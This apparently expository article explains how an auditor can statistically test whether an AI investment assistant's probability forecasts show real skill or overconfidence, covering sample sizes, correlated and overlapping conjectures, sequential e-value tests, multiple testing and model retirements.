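The assistant beats the baseline by 0.50² − 0.45² = 0.0475 when one of these conjectures comes true, and loses by 0.55² − 0.50² = 0.0525 when one fails. Its average gain is 0.55 × 0.0475 − 0.45 × 0.0525 = 0.0025. The standard deviation of the gain is about 0.05, twenty times the average.

The auditor has to decide how often the test may go wrong. A common choice allows a 5% chance of finding skill in an assistant that is no better than the baseline, and requires an 80% chance of finding skill that exists, which statisticians call the test's power. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a public test of AI forecasters, give a formula for the number of independent conjectures this takes:

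n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / average gain)² × (standard deviation of the gain)²

The two constants come from the normal distribution, where 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and 20% lies more than 0.842 above it. With an average gain of 0.0025 and a standard deviation of 0.04975, n is about 2,450.

A calibrated assistant's average gain is the square of its edge over the base rate, so an assistant with twice the edge needs about a quarter as many conjectures. The numbers in the table are rounded to the nearest ten.

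| What the auditor wants to show | Stated | True rate | Baseline | Independent conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better Brier score than the baseline | 55% | 55% | 50% | 2,450 |
| Better Brier score than the baseline | 57% | 57% | 52% | 2,420 |
| Better Brier score than the baseline | 60% | 60% | 50% | 590 |
| Better Brier score than the baseline | 70% | 70% | 50% | 130 |
| Overconfidence | 60% | 55% | None | 600 |
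| Overconfidence | 70% | 55% | None | 60 |
| Prediction intervals too narrow | 80% | 69.3% | None | 100 |

Severe overconfidence takes few resolved conjectures to detect because the error is large. If an assistant assigns a 70% probability to each of 60 conjectures, 42 should come true, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If the true rate is 55%, only about 33 will. The last row uses the share of monthly returns that fell inside GPT-4o's intervals in the test by Chen and colleagues.

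If an auditor only wants to know whether the assistant can find conjectures that come true more than half the time, counting successes is enough and takes about 620 resolved conjectures. The Brier test needs more because a forecaster who says 55% gets a better Brier score than one who says 50% only if more than 52.5% of the conjectures come true.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's own headline figure is much lower, about 350 forecasts, but they assume an average gain of 0.02 and forecasts that differ from the market price by 15 percentage points. Few honest market conjectures differ that much from the base rate. In their simulation of 350 forecasts, three artificial agents had more information than the market, but their average gains were 0.003 to 0.005, and none was statistically significant.

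A bad forecaster can also win by luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off with one who knows the true probability of 50%. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his mathematics department's contest to forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by a margin of 0.002. He concludes that he probably got lucky, since only a margin above about 0.02 would have been convincing.

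### A hundred conjectures that count as five

These calculations assume independent outcomes. Suppose an assistant says in December that each of 100 European shares will rise by June. A crash in March would make most of the conjectures fail together. If any two outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the conjectures carry as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

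Zhang applied this formula to three models that made nearly the same errors. With n = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 5. Adding more shares hardly helps because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, so even 10,000 such conjectures over the same six months would count as about 5.

Conjectures about relative returns help because a market-wide move affects both sides of the comparison. If the assistant instead says that each share will beat a broad index, the correlation might fall to 0.02, and 100 conjectures would count as about 34 independent ones. The gain is smaller if all 100 are bank shares, which tend to beat the index or trail it together. Shorter horizons also help because more separate periods fit into a year. The next table assumes 100 conjectures per period, independent periods, and the two correlations above.

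| Type of conjecture | Effective number per year | Time to reach 2,450 | Time to reach 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, six months | 10 | 255 years | 6 years |
| Relative return, six months | 67 | 37 years | 1 year |
| Direction, one week | 250 | 10 years | 3 months |
| Relative return, one week | 1,745 | 17 months | 2 weeks |

The shortest times are too optimistic because they rely on knowing the correlation. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a study of language-model tests whose problems come from only a few sources, explains that the usual corrections underestimate the uncertainty when there are few groups. With a single group, no method can estimate from the results how much groups differ. The same applies to market periods, so an auditor can't learn from two weeks how much the assistant's success varies from week to week. The auditor can use decades of past prices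 to estimate how often shares rise together, but those prices don't show whether the assistant tends to make its mistakes in the same week.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a forecaster's results over one period may depend on a few correct guesses, and recommends testing over several separate periods. An assistant that guessed correctly in January that interest rates would fall could get hundreds of conjectures right for that one reason.

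### Overlapping horizons

An assistant that issues a six-month conjecture about the same fund every week makes 52 a year. Two consecutive conjectures share 25 of their 26 weeks, so they nearly always succeed or fail together. The year contains only two six-month periods that don't overlap, so the other 50 conjectures add little information about skill.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) had this problem in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, with monthly forecasts of inflation up to twelve months ahead. They split the twelve-month forecasts into twelve series, each with one forecast a year, so that forecasts within a series don't overlap. They then calculated the evidence in each series and averaged the results. Their euro-area record had 175 monthly forecasts at the one-month horizon, but each of the twelve series had only about 14.

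Their results also show why an auditor should check when errors occur. One family of models was overconfident mainly during upheavals, such as the financial crisis in the United States and the post-pandemic rise in inflation in the euro area. A single test of the whole record can miss such episodes, especially when forecasts are too high in one period and too low in another.

### Comparing two forecasters

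Some conjectures are harder to forecast than others, which adds noise to a forecaster's average Brier score. Averaging the differences between two forecasters' scores on the same conjectures removes much of that noise. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a standard error of 0.0189 for the experts' average Brier score on 157 questions, more than seven times the gain of 0.0025 that the auditor hopes to find.

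MacKay gives a limit for the remaining noise. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ (the root-mean-square difference), the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores is at most δ/√N for N independent conjectures. The auditor can calculate this limit without knowing the true probabilities. For example, if two assistants typically differ by 10 percentage points over 100 conjectures, their average scores would need to differ by more than 0.02 (two standard deviations) before the auditor could reasonably rule out luck.

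The standard test for such gaps is the one that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic:

test statistic = average difference / its standard error

Suppose there is one conjecture a week for 400 weeks, and the differences have a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is 0.05/√400, or 0.0025, so the test statistic is 0.004/0.0025, or 1.6. That is just below the 1.645 needed for significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If there are many conjectures each week, the auditor should average the differences within each week and treat each weekly average as one observation.

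When horizons overlap, the standard error must also include the correlations between nearby differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimated variance is often negative in short records, which leaves the usual statistic undefined. Using only non-overlapping conjectures avoids this problem but leaves fewer conjectures to test.

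The test compares two sets of forecasts. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* stresses that the test was never intended for comparing models. If an assistant wins, the auditor learns that its logged forecasts were better, but the reason might be its news feed or instructions rather than its language model.

### Checking before the end

The Diebold-Mariano test requires the auditor to fix the number of conjectures in advance. An auditor who checks every month and stops at the first significant result will too often mistake luck for skill. In a simulation in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021), an ordinary test at the 5% level wrongly found a difference 12% of the time when the researchers also checked after 150, 300 and 450 of the 600 forecasts.

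An alternative, the e-value, measures evidence by how much money an imaginary gambler has. The gambler starts with €1 and bets against the claim that the baseline is at least as good as the assistant. If the claim is true, no betting strategy has an expected profit, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check every day and declare the assistant better as soon as the total reaches €20.

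For an assistant that says 55% against a baseline of 50%, the gambler can multiply the capital by 0.55/0.525, or 1.048, after each success and by 0.45/0.475, or 0.947, after each failure. If the true rate is 55%, the capital takes about 2,400 independent conjectures on average to reach €20. For an 80% chance of reaching €20, the auditor needs about 3,400 conjectures, compared with 2,450 for a test whose length is fixed in advance, because the freedom to stop early reduces the test's power somewhat.

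Telling skill from luck takes more evidence when forecast horizons overlap. For twelve-month forecasts issued monthly, one rule that Grob and colleagues use multiplies the threshold by e × ln(12), or about 6.8, so the gambler needs about €135 instead of €20.

Henzi and Ziegel test the claim that the baseline is at least as good on every occasion. Rejecting that claim might only mean that the assistant is better on some occasions. Choe and Ramdas (*Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, 2021) test which forecaster is better on average. They also calculate a confidence sequence, which gives a range for the average difference after each result, with 95% confidence that all the ranges are correct. The auditor can therefore publish each new range as results arrive. They say that finding a tight range of this kind for overlapping forecasts is an open problem.

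Choe and Ramdas tried their method on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing forecasts by the website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds. The odds had the better Brier score, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. An edge of 0.0025 in market conjectures is near the top of that range, and share prices are less independent of one another than the results of baseball games.

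Sequential tests are better suited to catching overconfidence. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops e-values for this purpose. An e-value can be read as the capital of a gambler who starts with €1 and bets against the assistant's stated probabilities. If the assistant says 70% and the gambler suspects the true rate is 55%, the capital grows by half after each wrong conjecture and shrinks by about a fifth after each correct one. If the suspicion is right, the capital reaches €20 after about 60 independent conjectures on average.

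An auditor who checks only overall results can miss errors that occur in particular conditions. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) audited a forecasting model called Chronos-2 on shop sales. The model's forecasts often passed an overall check but failed when the audit took account of sales promotions and Saturdays. An investment assistant's intervals could fail in the same way. Suppose outcomes should fall below the interval 10% of the time. If they do so 5% of the time in calm markets and 30% in turbulent ones, and a fifth of the conjectures come from turbulent markets, the overall rate is still exactly 10%. The auditor should therefore record recent volatility with each conjecture and test calm and turbulent markets separately.

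### Testing many assistants

If an auditor tests 20 assistants without skill at the 5% level, one will pass on average. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each assistant must pass at 0.25%. For an assistant with a five-point edge, this raises the number of independent conjectures needed from 2,450 to about 5,270. With e-values, the threshold rises from €20 to €400.

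A less strict correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of unskilled assistants among those the auditor declares skilled. The usual method ranks the assistants by p-value, the chance that an assistant without skill would do at least as well. With 20 assistants and a 5% limit, it finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.25%, and declares the k assistants with the smallest p-values skilled. Henzi and Ziegel note that e-values have advantages here. For example, a similar method with e-values keeps the rate within the limit however strongly the assistants' results are correlated, which matters when many of them expect the same shares to rise.

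The auditor must include every test they run in the correction. Testing one assistant separately on banks, currencies and bonds, and then testing each of its five versions, creates as many chances for a lucky result as testing several assistants. The auditor should name one main test in advance and treat results from the others as tentative until they are checked on new conjectures.

### Models that retire before their conjectures fall due

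Developers often replace a model before its longer conjectures resolve. According to a table in *Clarification needed*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, after about 16 months. A twelve-month conjecture from that version therefore resolves before the shutdown only if the model made it in its first four months.

Chatbot users may lose access to a model sooner than developers do. Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice, while developers kept their access. By then, the vast majority of ChatGPT use had moved to GPT-5.2. When a twelve-month conjecture is scored, hardly any clients may still be using the model that made it.

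The assistant can log a companion conjecture with a short horizon. When it says that the bank fund will probably do better by June, it also gives a probability for the next week and the next month. These companions can expose overconfidence while the model is still in use. They are weaker evidence of long-range skill, since a model that interprets the day's news well may have no skill at predicting next year's bank profits. The auditor can check whether the models with the best weekly scores also did best over twelve months, but that takes years.

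Another option is to ask the new model every open question on the day it arrives. If the old model is still available, it should answer the same questions on the same day with the same news. Comparing the new answers with the old model's original ones would be unfair, because later forecasts are easier. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* uses this paired design for models that answered the same questions, but when the questions are still open, the outcomes can't be in either model's training data. The new model starts with hundreds of conjectures, some due within weeks, but it still needs about as many results as any other forecaster. If the two models typically differ by 10 percentage points and the new one is right, the auditor needs about 620 independent conjectures to show it.

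The operator can also pool results by system, treating the instructions, data, corrections and successive models as one forecaster. Three models with 800 independent conjectures each would together almost reach 2,450. The pooled score measures how well the operator has run its service, which may interest a client who expects to use it through several updates. But it can obscure a new model's poor results. If earlier models beat the baseline by 0.0025 over 2,000 conjectures and the new one trails it by 0.02 over 200, the pooled result is still slightly positive.

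These methods work best together. The auditor can pool conjectures by system to test for skill, which takes thousands of conjectures, and test each model separately for overconfidence, which can take as few as 60. Re-asking the open questions after an update gives an early warning if the update has made the forecasts worse.

### What an audit can settle in a year

Some faults show up before any conjecture resolves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for probabilities of related events based on share returns, then calculated how much a trader could win for certain by betting against them. Suppose an assistant gives fund A a 57% chance of beating fund B, and fund B a 52% chance of beating fund A. The probabilities add up to 109%. If each bet pays €1, a trader who sells both at those prices collects €1.09 and pays out at most €1. Andrews and Sarkar found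 substantial inconsistency of this kind, and irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times worse. Consistent probabilities can still be wrong, so passing this test is only weak evidence of skill.

For a service that logs 100 relative-return conjectures a week, with the correlation of 0.02 assumed above, a year's audit could reach these verdicts:

| Question | Verdict within a year? |
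|---|---|
| Do its probabilities contradict each other? | Yes, on the first day |
| Do its weekly 70% conjectures come true only 55% of the time? | Yes, within a few months |
| Are its weekly 80% intervals much too narrow in ordinary markets? | Yes |
| Does it have a ten-point edge over the weekly base rate? | Probably |
| Does it have a five-point edge over the weekly base rate? | Perhaps: the test would find it about two-thirds of the time |
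| Does it have a small edge at six or twelve months? | No |
| Which of two similar assistants is better? | No |
| Do its intervals hold up in a crash? | Only if one happens, and one crash is weak evidence |

Failing a test for a five-point edge doesn't prove that an assistant lacks one, because an assistant with that edge would still fail about a third of the time. The auditor should therefore report the range of gains that fits the data as well as whether the assistant passed. An assistant that makes only six-month calls on market direction produces the equivalent of about ten independent conjectures a year, which is too few even to show that calls it gave a 70% probability should have been given 55%.
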